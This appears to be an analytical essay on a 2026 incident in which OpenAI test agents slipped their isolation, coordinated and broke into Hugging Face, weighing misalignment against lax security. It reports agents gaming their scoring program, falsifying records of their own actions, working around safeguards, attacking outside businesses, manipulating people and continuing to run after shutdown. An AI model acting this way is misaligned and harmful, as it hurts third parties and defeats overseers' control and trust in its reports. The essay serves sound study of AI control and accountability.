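Some invented numbers show how the two positions fit together. Suppose people ask for the right thing 99% of the time, and the system does what they ask 90% of the time. If these are independent, and a wrong request never leads to the right result, the result is right in

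$$0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.891$$

of all cases, or about 89%. Perfectly wise users would raise this to 90%, but no amount of wisdom on their part could raise it further. A perfectly obedient system would raise it to 99%, and all the remaining risk would then come from its users.

If the two figures were swapped, wiser users would make the bigger difference. We therefore need measurements to help determine whether AI is mainly a problem of use or of control, and the answer may differ between a chatbot and an agent that works alone for hours. The 90% also results from people's decisions, since engineers choose how to train the system and managers choose when to release it.

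A wrong result doesn't always do harm, because a safeguard may catch it. In this example, 1,090 of 10,000 requests go wrong. If downstream safeguards stop 99% of these, about 11 do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor hope to reduce the number of harmful results, which is possible without improving either the users or the model.

But the safeguards might not work equally well against every failure. Suppose the agent actively looks for a way around the safeguards in 50 of the 1,090 cases, and they stop only half of those 50. Then 25 of those cases cause harm, along with about 10 of the other 1,040, and the total rises from 11 to about 35. Those who doubt that control is enough expect attempts to get around safeguards to become more common and harder to stop as agents improve. The July breach was an early example of agents working around limits people had set.

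### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking exercises and meant to isolate them from each other, but the isolation had a gap. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

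Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve because of flaws in the test. They looked for a way to trick the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this program worked. They believed it would check whether they had solved the exercises by the intended method. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

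The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Some also joined experiments that could have made them fail their own exercises, because the results would help the other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an online version of the report, mentions one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

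The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove confidential details, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Their remit did not include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

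### Misaligned agents or careless security?

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two opposite reactions to the breach. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment and expect such failures to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Security practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

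METR found that the agents recognised the limits of their task and attacked anyway, which supports the safety researchers on one important point. Clearer instructions might have been enough if the agents had misunderstood those limits.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) explains the breach as a sign of limited intelligence. A person whose plan keeps failing can ask whether it still makes sense. Archer and Suhendra argue that language models can't do this and only continue a story already under way. Their account fits the hundreds of agents that kept working on impossible exercises. The agent that refused to join is harder to explain, though one case proves little. For Hugging Face, it made no practical difference whether the agents had a conflicting aim or failed to question the one they had.

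The case for negligence rests on the gap in the isolation and on the warnings that OpenAI received before the attack. In *Downwind of the Labs*, a Cloud Security Alliance post, Mogull (2026) compares the breach to an industrial accident that spreads into the surrounding community. The comparison exposes a weakness in the idea that risk depends on wise use, because Hugging Face was not using these agents and so could not have protected itself by using them more wisely.

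Misalignment helps explain why the agents tried to break in, and poor security explains why they were able to. OpenAI both trained the agents and ran the network that was supposed to contain them.

Other incidents of 2026 had different mixtures of causes. The Hindustan Times lists four that Anthropic disclosed, all in evaluations that had mistakenly given the models access to the internet:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
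- An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then got into an outside system and read a user's personal information.
- An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before it backed off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

The Opus 4.7 case looks mostly like a set-up error, since the agent attacked roughly what its task described. Opus 4.6 apparently tried to stop but couldn't. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) stresses that in three of that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions.

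### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded

The breach fits poorly with two predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay predicted that a system that broke rules to reach its goal would be shut down and redesigned immediately. But OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access in May, and the company didn't stop the last of the models involved until the end of July. The essay also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. Many of the July agents failed at their exercises but still broke into a real company.

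In September, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed how unevenly AI's abilities develop, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. They now agree with AI safety researchers that preventing loss of control urgently requires both technical work and new policies.

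They still see the incidents as mainly a security problem. They say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, although controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. They think developers would achieve more by spending additional money on control than on alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and want developers and governments to defend against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

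They also see these incidents as support for their view that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for society to react. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This is a fair description of the known incidents, but an agent that hid its actions well would not have been noticed, so we can't judge from them how good the best-hidden agents are.

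The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster progress, disputes the main conclusion. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the original essay, rejects, among other claims, the claim that control without alignment is enough to limit the risk. The disagreement is mostly about future systems. Both sides can accept that better security would have stopped the July agents and still disagree about whether it would stop much more capable ones.

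### Who is responsible?

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" at all. In their view, the agents' outputs were simply the result of processes and decisions made by people. They have assembled a timeline of those decisions from OpenAI's own disclosures and other reports:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but shut nothing down. |
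| 27 June | A monitoring alert led to the discovery of more communication between agents. Staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
| 5–7 July | An alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved in the breach, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. |
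| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models, then stopped training and use, and finally found one version still running. |

This is strong evidence that management could have prevented the breach. The tests resumed only four days before the attack began, and the alerts had worked. Nguyen and colleagues also note that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work.

They go too far in claiming there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. OpenAI's commands to stop took effect, but the company found an active version four days after it had stopped training and use. Operators don't have full control of programs they don't know are running, even if each one would obey a command. People also make every decision behind a bridge that collapses, but engineers still have to find out which part failed.

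A company can be fully responsible for an outcome that it neither wanted nor foresaw. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept this. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, but add that assigning responsibility doesn't by itself prevent the next incident.

Some writers point to motives instead. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. On the other side, *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Either claim may be correct, but neither helps explain what the agents did.

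Who is responsible for a harm affects which rules are fair. In their 2026 essay on government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions that burden AI companies for harm done by malicious users. The July breach involved no malicious user, and regulators would be restricting the company that ran the agents. The objection is therefore a weak argument against rules on how companies test their agents.

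Rules that require testing should also require the tests to be secure. The Hindustan Times reports that the leaders of Finland and Norway have called for mandatory tests before a model's release. The July agents did their damage during a test, so such a rule would have helped only if it included that requirement.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

We can infer little about the causes of incidents from their number. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The increase of about 8% could reflect worse behaviour, weaker security, more agents in use or more thorough reporting.

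The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents using social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. This suggests a difference between the models, but only if both had similar tasks and a similar number of attempts.

The best evidence would come from running the July tests again with one change at a time. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents join an attack on a simulated company under the original conditions. If investigators close the gap in the isolation and 580 agents still try to attack but none succeeds, then ordinary security would have prevented the breach, but the tendency to attack remains. If they leave the gap open, replace the impossible exercises with solvable ones, and only 20 agents attack, then the faulty test triggered most of the behaviour. If they retrain the model without the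 episodes that rewarded cheating, and the number falls to 100, then training was a major cause. All three results could occur in the same set of tests.

METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants them to be able to search the training data for similar incidents and, for the most thorough inquiries, remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. A reader of the online version of METR's report wanted an outside body with the access and editorial independence of America's transport accident investigators, by law if necessary.

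To judge whether managers were negligent, investigators need to know who saw each alert, what the company would have lost by stopping the tests, and why it resumed them on 7 July. Experiments on models can't provide this information. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Interviews may be particularly important, because Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes.

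The dispute over whether control is enough without alignment will take longer to settle. Evaluators could test each new generation of agents against the best security available at the time, in a sealed copy of a real network. If the agents' success rate stays low as they become more capable, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's cautious optimism that control can keep pace. If it rises even with every known safeguard installed, neither negligent companies nor unwise users could explain the trend.
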